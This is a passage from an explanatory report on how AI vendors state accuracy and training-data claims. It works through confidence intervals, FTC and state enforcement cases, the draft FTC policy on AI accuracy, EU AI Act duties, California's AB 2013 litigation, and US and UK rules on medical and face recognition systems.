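Suppose a company tests a program that detects collapsed lungs. It uses 200 chest X-rays, each from a different patient, and the program is right about 196 of them. That is 98%, but another 200 X-rays would probably give a slightly different figure. A margin of two standard errors either way works badly so close to 100%, because a perfect score would have a margin of zero. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative:

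(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of right answers, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. For 196 right answers out of 200, the range is 95.0% to 99.2%, so the program's error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.0%.

| Right answers | Share right | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 196 of 200 | 98% | 95.0% to 99.2% |
| 1,960 of 2,000 | 98% | 97.3% to 98.5% |
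| 19,600 of 20,000 | 98% | 97.8% to 98.2% |
| 200 of 200 | 100% | 98.1% to 100% |

Even a perfect score on 200 cases would barely support a claim of "at least 98%". The range also accounts only for chance, so the program's accuracy could fall well outside it at a hospital with older scanners or younger patients than those in the test.

A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms. Suppose 40 of the 200 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and the program missed three of these and raised one false alarm among the other 160. Its accuracy is 98%, but its miss rate for collapsed lungs is 7.5%, with a range of 2.6% to 19.9%.

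The 98% also depends on the mix of cases. If half the X-rays had shown a collapsed lung, the same two error rates would have given an accuracy of about 96%. Buyers can combine the error rates with their own base rate, as in the face recognition examples, but they can't do this with the accuracy figure alone.

A seller should quote the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the same threshold, and state whether the product comes with that setting. If the two rates come from different thresholds, buyers can't get both at once.

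A test of 200 X-rays is too small to compare groups. If the program made two errors on 100 women and two on 100 men, its true error rate for either sex could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. The company could report those counts, but it could not honestly advertise that the program works equally well for both.

With these details, the claim might read:

> In a March 2026 test, version 2.1 was right about 196 of 200 chest X-rays (98%, with a 95% range of 95.0% to 99.2%). At the threshold we ship, it missed 3 of the 40 collapsed lungs (7.5%, range 2.6% to 19.9%) and raised a false alarm on 1 of the other 160 X-rays (0.6%, range 0.1% to 3.5%). Each X-ray came from a different adult at one of two Ohio hospitals in 2025, and we used none of them to build the product. It made two errors on the 100 women and two on the 100 men, too few to compare the sexes. We have not tested it on children or with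 portable scanners. Two radiologists determined the correct answers without seeing the product's. We paid an outside laboratory to run the test.

The version number and date matter because an update can change the error rates. The buyer should know if a laboratory was paid for its testing, although payment does not make the results wrong. An advertisement with room for only one line could read "Right about 196 of 200 adult chest X-rays from two hospitals" and link to the rest.

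If the product displays a confidence score, the seller should publish a separate calibration table for that score, because an advertised accuracy figure such as 98% does not describe any single answer.

### Describing the training data

A useful description lets buyers judge whether their own cases resemble the ones the system learned from. For the X-ray program, it might read:

> We trained the program on 52,000 X-rays of 31,000 adults, taken at four hospitals in Ohio and Texas between 2016 and 2023. We took the labels from radiologists' written reports and did not check them individually. About 3% of the patients were under 30. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, and the program may have learned to recognise the tube.

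As with test cases, the number of people matters as much as the number of images. Knowing the period the images cover helps a buyer spot outdated equipment or treatments. The last sentence of the example may be the most valuable, because a hospital that wants to find collapsed lungs before treatment would know to test the program on patients without tubes.

The phrase "Trained on diverse data from around the world" gives a buyer none of this information. Even a detailed description of the training data doesn't prove that a system works. A system trained on faces from every continent can still have a higher error rate for some groups, so a company needs test results to support any claim about equal performance. Some laws require developers to publish information about training data whether or not they advertise it, as the next section explains.

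### Model cards and datasheets

Researchers have devised two standard formats for describing accuracy and training data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and labelling methods, suitable uses and maintainer. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card lists the finished model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its error rates, broken down by groups of people and by conditions such as lighting.

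A seller could copy the two example statements above into a model card. However, the format does not itself compel disclosure. The developer decides which sections to complete, and can fill in the limitations section with a warning that "performance may vary" without saying where the product fails.

Developers often neglect the parts of a model's documentation that buyers need most. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers completed the training section most consistently, while the evaluation and limitations sections were among the least complete. Many of these models are free, so commercial sellers may behave differently.

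Large companies also disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, reports an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. Training data was one of the areas in which companies disclosed least. The researchers changed their criteria and added companies between the two editions, so the drop in the average may overstate the decline in disclosure.

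### What the law expects behind a claim

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits deceptive business practices in the United States. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC also treats a factual claim as deceptive if the seller lacked adequate evidence when making it, even if later tests support the claim.

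The first step is to work out what the claim would mean to a reasonable buyer, including anything it implies. Sayyed (2026) writes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, that if an implied meaning isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs other evidence of how people understand it, such as a survey. Sayyed also says that the seller's motive is irrelevant and that fine print does not correct a prominent claim that contradicts it. Boasts that ordinary customers don't take seriously, which lawyers call puffery, are generally safe. The term probably covers "like an expert in your pocket", but it does not cover a claim of being "98.3% accurate".

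Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that a company must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of its words. A hospital could reasonably take "98% accurate" to mean that the X-ray program finds 98% of collapsed lungs. The program found only 37 of 40, or 92.5%, so the company would be safer with the longer claim.

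### IntelliVision and "zero bias"

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software that other firms built into products such as home security panels. On its website, the company advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on millions of faces, and it told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. It also claimed that nobody could fool the software with a photograph or video.

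In its complaint in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC compared IntelliVision's claims with public test results from NIST, the US standards institute, to which the company had submitted its software. As of December 2023, the software was not among the 100 best that NIST had tested, measured by how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person. Its error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim of zero bias, and its tests of the anti-spoofing feature were too weak to support its absolute promise about that feature.

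The company had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and then generated several variants of each. Twenty variants per person would have produced two million images, but still of only 100,000 people. Such variants can help a network handle different angles and lighting, but they add no information about what other people look like. Stating both the number of images and the number of people would have been accurate and still useful as advertising.

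The word "bias" made the case harder. Ferguson supported the complaint but did not want the FTC to declare that an unbiased system must have equal error rates for every group. Someone might instead judge bias by the developer's intentions, or by how hard the developer tried to avoid disparities. IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, and a reasonable customer might assume it meant equal error rates. A seller can avoid this dispute by leaving out the word and publishing the error rates for each group.

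IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent tests to support them, but it includes no fine or refunds.

### Workado and the wrong test data

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company advertised an accuracy of 98.3% for text from several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and described the detector as "Trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". An unlimited subscription cost $49 a month.

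According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company did not build, train or test the model behind its AI-text detector. It used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published its results on several kinds of text. Workado advertised the result for academic writing, although it sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday prose. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

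The 98.3% was therefore a real result, but Workado advertised it for the wrong use. Buyers could not have detected this from the percentage, but those who wanted to check blog posts could have if the claim had named the test cases ("98.3% of research abstracts").

The FTC mixed up two measures as well. In its April 2025 press release, it gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53%, but that figure was the share of AI-written text the detector caught. In its complaint, it called the detector's performance on AI-written marketing text "barely better than a coin toss". If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI passages, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human passages, whereas a coin toss would have identified about half. The detector was much worse than advertised, but better than a coin toss. Even so, a 4% false alarm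 rate would mean about 40 wrongly suspected students for every 1,000 honest essays.

An exhibit to the complaint shows that Workado also presented the detector's score as the overall probability that a human had written the text. The FTC challenged the 98% accuracy claim but not the claim about the score. The score on a single essay may matter more to a student accused of cheating than the detector's overall accuracy, and nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone had checked the score's calibration.

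The final order of August 2025 prohibits Workado from making unsupported claims for 20 years and requires it to email its subscribers about the case. Workado and IntelliVision must both keep detailed records of their tests. The list of required records is a good source of questions for a buyer to ask any vendor.

| Record | Company | What a buyer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the test data and number of cases in each class | Workado | Whether the mix resembles the buyer's own cases |
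| Steps to keep training cases out of the test | Workado | Whether the system had already seen the answers |
| Reasons why the test suits the expected use | Workado | Whether results on abstracts apply to advertisements |
| Counts of each kind of right and wrong answer | Workado | The miss and false alarm rates |
| Number of images and of different people | IntelliVision | How much independent evidence the test provides |
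| Techniques used to alter the images | IntelliVision | Whether variants have inflated the count |
| Evidence that contradicts the claim | Both | Whether the seller chose its best result |

### Evolv and a claim about all weapons

Evolv Technologies sold AI-based security scanners to schools. In a November 2024 statement, Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, summarised allegations that Evolv had claimed, without adequate support, that its scanners could detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and do both better than metal detectors.

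No test can prove the claim that a scanner detects all weapons, which a single miss would disprove. According to the FTC's announcement, an Evolv scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. Evolv could have published the rates of misses and false alarms at each sensitivity setting, which would have shown schools how many more searches and staff a more sensitive setting would require.

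As with live face recognition, a false alarm rate can be given as a share of the people scanned or of the alarms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that a trial of Evolv's scanners in the New York subway produced 118 false positives in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. The false positives were 4.3% of the scans but, if each knife set off one alarm, 91% of the alarms.

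The settlement required Evolv to tell school customers that they could cancel multi-year contracts. Holyoak supported the complaint but objected to this term. For a school that bought the scanners because of the advertising, the right to cancel is worth much more than the email Workado had to send.

### Texas and the hallucination rate

States can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' conditions and treatment. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

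Such a low rate is very hard to establish. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The figure also means little until someone defines "severe" and says whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or facts. If each summary contained 20 facts, one error per 100,000 facts would be one per 5,000 summaries.

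Under the settlement, when Pieces uses a metric to market its generative AI, it must either clearly define the metric and explain how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing in line with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and the kinds of data and models behind it.

Pieces has to show its customers how it arrived at a number, which is a useful step beyond the FTC's orders against Workado and IntelliVision, which require those companies to have evidence and keep it for the regulator. But defining a metric does not make it accurate. A hospital would still have to check a sample of summaries itself, and with a claimed rate near one severe error in 100,000, it would probably find none whether or not the claim was true.

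### Sellers who publish nothing

None of these cases obliges a company to publish accuracy figures if it makes no claim about accuracy. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent tests of Workado's detector. The second group also wanted the company to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. In letters attached to the order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC declined both requests because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient.

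An omission is usually deceptive only if it makes what the seller did say misleading. A company that calls its product "advanced AI for busy clinics" has promised very little, while a competitor that publishes a 7.5% miss rate has made a claim that regulators can check and rivals can attack. Deception law therefore deters false figures much better than it encourages true ones, and a legislature that wants every seller to publish figures would have to create a separate duty.

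### The FTC's draft statement on AI accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC released a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which applies deception law to how companies design their models. The draft followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI outputs.

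The argument is that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, and that customers rely on this. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them. It can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

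The draft recognises that users may want fiction, or a balance of accuracy with other qualities such as brevity and clarity. It makes exceptions for cybersecurity and for restrictions on constitutionally unprotected speech. It also treats hallucinations that result from technological limits differently from deliberate steering. The draft would probably not cover a language model that is badly calibrated by accident, and its main argument would not require companies to publish error rates or confidence scores.

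When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) also criticised state law, saying that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Colorado has since repealed and replaced that act, and that the draft also criticises the replacement because it makes developers liable for discriminatory outcomes. The FTC argues that companies might sacrifice accuracy to avoid this liability and hide that they had done so. In its view, federal law would override state laws that conflict with it in this way.

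### Objections to the draft

Critics dispute whether "accuracy" has a clear enough meaning to support the rule. In their *Comments* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that it does for a medical classifier with labelled cases. Single facts in a chatbot's answer can also be right or wrong. But the groups call accuracy "incoherent" as a description of a language model's overall behaviour, because most requests have no single correct answer.

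In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen describes asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and getting three different lists, all defensible. The firm also argues that no neutral model exists before developers start to steer it. Developers have to decide, for instance, when a model should guess and when it should express uncertainty. That choice directly affects calibration, and the draft gives no way to tell which setting would count as the "best" output.

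These objections are strong against a general standard of accuracy but weaker against a narrow one. If a company promised to answer only from a customer's documents but secretly used other sources, it would have broken a promise that anyone could test. Sayyed recommends limiting the policy to verifiable claims like this.

ZwillGen also objects that the draft treats reducing bias as a loss of accuracy, when it often makes a system more accurate for people it used to serve badly. Its main example is better training data for face recognition. The general point is sound, but the British police inspectors' findings contradict ZwillGen's claim that face recognition systems now work equally well for every group.

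Sayyed's main criticism is that the FTC, which demands proof from advertisers, has too little evidence for its own claims. It infers a single industry-wide promise from different companies' slogans, many of which are puffery. It also cites a figure that users accept over 90% of AI outputs without checking them, which may show that people rely on the systems but not what they believe about how developers trained them. The draft's main evidence that companies secretly distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

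The three advocacy groups consider the draft unconstitutional. They argue that deciding how a model answers is editorial judgement, and they compare the policy to a rule requiring newspapers to either convince a federal agency that they are accurate or carry a disclaimer. They also warn that a future FTC could use the same power over what models say about vaccines or climate science. Sayyed is more cautious about whether the constitution protects these design choices, a question the Supreme Court has not decided. But he too notes that the draft's examples of improper steering all involve aims such as equity, while it exempts undisclosed safety refusals.

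Sayyed finds the argument about state law weak on the draft's own terms. If disclosure prevents deception, a company can comply with both Colorado's law and the ban on deception by following the state law and telling its customers that it does. Courts would also give little weight to an agency's opinion in a policy statement. In *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), the law firm BCLP calls such statements the least binding form of guidance.

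None of these critics objects to the older rule that sellers need evidence for their claims. Sayyed explicitly supports the cases against IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado, and ZwillGen argues that the same approach is enough for AI in general. Comments on the draft closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

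## What current law requires to be disclosed

Advertising law rarely requires a seller that makes no claims to publish figures, so a general duty to disclose must come from other rules. The European Union, several US states, US health regulators and Britain's data-protection authority have all adopted such rules. Most concern a product's overall accuracy or its training data. None of the texts described below expressly requires a calibrated confidence score on each output, although parts of the EU AI Act could support an argument that any score a product shows must be explained.

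### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes accuracy duties only on providers of high-risk systems. Providers are companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Annex III lists some high-risk systems by use, including programs that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. The rest are built into products already covered by EU safety laws. In the 2024 text, these products included medical devices. An app that identifies wild plants would not normally count as high-risk.

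The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare a system's accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. *Article 13* gives a fuller list of what those instructions must contain, though several items are conditional.

| Item in the instructions | Condition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy that users can expect, the metrics, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | None |
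| Human oversight measures, including technical ones that help deployers interpret outputs | None |
| Performance for particular people or groups | "When appropriate" |
| Relevant information about training, validation and test data | "When appropriate" |
| The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | "Where applicable" |
| Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "Where applicable" |

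If the X-ray program that was right about 196 of 200 images were classed as high-risk, its maker would have to give hospitals the accuracy figure, name the metric and warn them if it knew that portable scanners made errors more likely. The duty concerns the accuracy hospitals can expect, so a result from unusually clear images would not be enough if the maker knew that hospitals would use worse ones. For a face-matching system, the same wording should cover the size of the gallery, which strongly affects how many candidates are wrong.

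The instructions go to the deployer, such as a hospital or police force. Article 13 gives nothing to the patient or suspect.

Neither article names the metrics a provider must use, so a face recognition company might declare that its system finds 99% of the people in a gallery and omit the false match rate. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces a passage from the act's preamble that urges providers to describe performance clearly and without misleading statements. A regulator could cite the passage against that selective figure, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot add a duty.

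The first paragraph of Article 13 requires providers to design systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, but the words "confidence", "probability" and "calibration" do not appear in the article. If a product displays a similarity score of "93%" and police officers take it for a probability, its provider would struggle to argue that the design meets this requirement. The provider could fix the problem by explaining the scale or removing the number. The article therefore arguably requires providers to explain any score they display, without requiring them to display one or to ensure that it matches the results.

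*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper on these two articles by the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that much of the difficulty in applying them comes from the act's breadth, because the same few sentences have to cover very different techniques and uses. For a program that sorts job applications, people can disagree even about what counts as a "right" answer.

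### The postponement and the fines

No provider has to meet these duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the delay the package's most consequential change.

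The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now says the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The wait may be longer for systems already on sale, because the 2024 act exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. It set a deadline of 2030 for those intended for public authorities.

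Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). The ceiling for a company with a turnover of €2 billion would be €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps.

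### What the draft European standards ask about calibration

Technical standards could supply the detail that Articles 13 and 15 leave out. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal), the law presumes that the system meets the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, on how companies manage quality.

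One draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on evaluating computer vision systems, does deal with calibration. It defines ECE with the formula given earlier, using bins of equal width. A note adds that anyone who uses the measure must state the number of bins. That would help buyers, since the choice of bins can change the result, as Kumar and colleagues found with their ImageNet classifier. But the clause does not require the number of cases in each bin or a margin of error. Standards-drafting rules also treat notes as explanatory, so the requirement may have to move into the main text to be binding.

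The draft explains how to calculate ECE and more than 30 other measures, but it does not require companies to report ECE or set a limit that products must meet. It rejects using one metric for every task and warns that measurements taken at one time under defined conditions cannot guarantee stable performance at other times or under other conditions. It also asks for test data that represent real operating conditions. A vendor that used such data would learn much more about its scores than one that calculated ECE on clean images. The document is a draft, so it is not binding and may change.

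A broader standard on accuracy is at an earlier stage. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the standard covers terms, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, gives a start date of 4 August 2026. A companion standard on human oversight is further along. Its public consultation ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). These two standards could affect how confidence scores are shown more than the vision standard does, because one concerns what counts as accuracy and the other concerns how people supervise a system.

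### Europe's public summary of training data

The European Commission's *Article 53* already requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following an official template. Makers of free, open-source models must do so too, although the law exempts most of them from some other paperwork.

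The duty under the 2024 act began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then had until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the act allows the European Commission to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches.

The summary is meant to make training data more transparent and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. A photographer, for example, may need to know whether a company collected pictures from a particular website. Because it was designed for this purpose, the summary is of limited use to someone judging reliability. A hospital would need to know how many patients the data describe, how old they were and who labelled the scans, and a list of large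 sources may include none of these details.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to document their tests and the results, and to give regulators this documentation on request. Providers must also explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on it. The article does not require them to publish an error rate or show users a confidence score.

### California's twelve items

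California's AB 2013 also concerns training data. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. The summary must cover twelve items:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
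2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose.
3. The number of data points, for which a general range is enough.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data, or whether all of it is in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information.
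9. Whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why.
10. When the data were collected, and whether collection continues.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used, or still uses, synthetic data, meaning data that a program generated.

Jacqui Irwin, the state legislator who wrote the bill, said that consumers could use this information to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Some items would help with that. The collection period could show a lawyer that a model's information on case law is out of date, and the types of data might show that a model was trained mostly on English text. But nothing on the list concerns accuracy, the number of people the data describe or how well the data represent the system's users.

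The law covers only generative AI, which excludes most of the products in the earlier sections. It covers a chatbot that describes a chest X-ray but not a classifier that only labels the X-ray "collapsed lung", even if a doctor relies on both in the same way.

Developers can also satisfy several items with a single word or a wide range. In July 2026, almost seven months after AB 2013 took effect, Ben Rashkovich said that "the public knows almost nothing about what these models are trained on" (quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). Rashkovich, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, was defending the law in court, so his complaint suggests that even its supporters thought the first disclosures had revealed little. His remark is an advocate's judgement, not a count of how many developers answered each item properly.

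AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each violation. That is a weak incentive for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, unless a court finds a large number of separate violations.

### xAI's challenge on compelled speech

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argues that the law violates three parts of the US constitution because it forces the company to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague for a developer to know what to publish.

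On 4 March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal judge, declined to suspend the law while the case continued. He decided that xAI had not met the standard for a preliminary injunction, but xAI could still win the case. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* therefore slightly overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

The dispute about speech turns largely on which test the courts apply. Lawfare, a legal publication, sets out three standards for compelled speech.

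| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not broader than necessary | The district court |
| *Zauderer*, named after a 1985 case on a lawyer's advertisements | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome | A brief supporting California |

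xAI argues for strict scrutiny because AB 2013 dictates the content of what a company must say. Many laws fail that test. California's supporters reply that the disclosures are commercial speech, which the constitution protects less strongly. In their brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), they argue that this category extends beyond offers to sell something, and that the court should apply *Zauderer*.

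Bernal agreed that the speech was probably commercial, reasoning that the summaries help people choose between models in a market (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). That reasoning fits some of the twelve items better than others. A customer may well care when the data were collected, but it is harder to see how the date a developer first used them would affect a purchase. If the appeal court examines the list item by item, California may have to defend each item separately.

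The judge nevertheless applied intermediate scrutiny, which Lawfare points out is a tougher test than courts have traditionally used for disclosure rules. He also wrote that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its speech claim as the case develops.

xAI argued that the law threatened its trade secrets, calling it a "roadmap" for competitors. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too generally for the court to decide. The law weakens xAI's argument because a developer can give a broad range for the size of its datasets, which reveals little to a rival. But the same looseness supports xAI's other claim, that the law is vague, because a company cannot easily tell how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.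 Requiring more precise answers would make the law less vague but increase the risk to trade secrets.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, and the law stayed in force in the meantime. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling before the end of 2026. Other supporters include the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argues that large developers control most of what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can break that hold. According to Transformer, legal experts fear that a broad ruling for the company could endanger other transparency laws, existing and future. A narrow one, based on AB 2013's particular list, would do much less damage.

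### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets binding label requirements for some types of device. Its rule for medical image analysers, which point out possible abnormalities such as lung nodules, is one of the most detailed. The label must describe the intended patients, the software's inputs and outputs, and when it may fail, such as on poor images or for certain groups of patients. It must also summarise the performance tests, including the methods, characteristics of the test data, and results broken down by factors such as disease stage and scanner.

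This comes close to the model accuracy statement in the previous section. A device with false or misleading labelling is "misbranded" under federal law, and the government can ask a court to order its seizure or stop its sale. But the rule does not require the software to give a probability for each finding, so a hospital might have a label with detailed results for each type of scanner while the radiologist sees only a mark on the image.

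In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that labels describe the data used to develop the model, and includes an example model card. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, so even a recommendation to show confidence scores for every device would not create a legal duty to do so.

Another rule covers predictive tools inside electronic health records, such as programs that warn of sepsis. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give clinical users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, the data used to develop it, uses to avoid, checks for fairness, and measures of validity in the original data and in outside data. If a hospital adds another company's tool, the record software must have a place for the same information, but nobody has to fill it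 in. A developer that breaks the rule risks losing its certification, which many of its customers need to take part in federal payment programmes.

The rule lets developers choose how to measure validity. Many would choose AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If a sepsis tool doubled every probability, showing 20% instead of 10%, for example, it would overstate the risk but its AUC would stay the same. A developer could therefore meet the requirement without checking whether the probabilities shown to nurses were calibrated.

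In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the source attributes from its certification rules, as part of a wider effort to deregulate health software. If the attributes were removed, hospitals would have to ask for the same information in their purchasing contracts. Small clinics may lack the bargaining power to get it, even if large hospital groups can.

### Virginia's 98% rule and Colorado's new act

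Virginia sets a minimum accuracy for face recognition used by local police. Under a 2022 law, the state may approve a system only if NIST has tested its algorithm and found at least "98 percent true positives" on a relevant set of images. The algorithm's performance must also vary minimally by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Police chiefs must publish an annual report that names the algorithm and includes data or links about any outside tests.

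A true positive rate, like the detection rate in the British test, does not measure how often a returned person is the right one. A system with a false match rate of one in 10,000 could meet the 98% requirement and still return about 100 wrong people from a gallery of one million. The requirement therefore means little without a false match rate and a gallery size. NIST publishes error rates at particular settings, but Virginia's law does not specify which setting to use.

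Another part of the law probably does more to protect innocent people. Police may not use a face match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant, although a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence. Such a rule in Florida would have kept the "93% match" out of the application to arrest Robert Dillon. Officers who break the rules on permitted searches can be charged with a misdemeanour.

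Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers what types of data they had used for training, how they had evaluated performance and what limitations they knew of. Colorado replaced the act in 2026 with SB 26-189, whose implementing rules are still in draft. Companies that prepared for the 2024 requirements may therefore need to revise their plans, and can use the draft rules as a guide to what regulators may want.

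### British guidance on statistical guesses

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, most directly addresses whether a single output should be treated as fact. Its guidance on AI says that many systems produce a "statistically informed guess" about a person, and that organisations should make clear in their records that this is not a fact. They should also record where the data came from and which system made the inference.

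Under the guidance, a bank whose model predicts that a customer will miss payments should record that a named system predicted this from particular data, rather than just describe the customer as a bad payer. An employee who later reads the record will know that it could be wrong, and the customer has a clearer basis for challenging it.

The guidance doesn't call for a number, though. The same "AI estimate" label could go on a prediction that is right 95% of the time and on one that is right 55% of the time. The label would keep one department from mistaking another's guess for a fact, but it would not help anyone decide which guesses to check.

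The advice on labelling is a "should", which the regulator uses for what it expects organisations to do unless they have another way to comply. It uses "must" for legal duties. The legal duty behind the advice is the accuracy principle in UK data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Breaches can lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the guidance, a system can comply without being right every time.

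The Data Protection Act 2018 gives police forces a related duty to distinguish, as far as possible, between personal data based on facts and personal data based on personal assessments. It is debatable whether a face match counts as a "personal assessment", because software produces the first result and an operator then confirms it. If it does, the British investigators who treated matches as evidence were ignoring a distinction that their forces were legally required to record.

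### Whether any rule requires calibrated confidence

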